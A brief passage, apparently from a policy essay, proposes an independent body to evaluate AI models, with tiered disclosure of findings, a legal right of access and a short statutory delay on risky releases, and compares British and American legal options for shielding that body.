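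Some results would be too dangerous to publish in full. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The body would have to set these levels before it had any findings that embarrassed a government, because the government could otherwise classify them. The body would also need a legal right to examine models, or developers could avoid bad reports by refusing access.

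Dividing the task does less to prevent broken promises. A minister who has promised strict oversight can still approve a risky model once its release becomes attractive, though a published warning makes this more embarrassing. Legislators could also let the body delay a release briefly, perhaps for 30 days, whenever a model exceeded a level of risk set by law. The minister could end the delay early only by publicly explaining why.

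Britain could give a body both that power and protection from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, American legislators may have to choose between the two.
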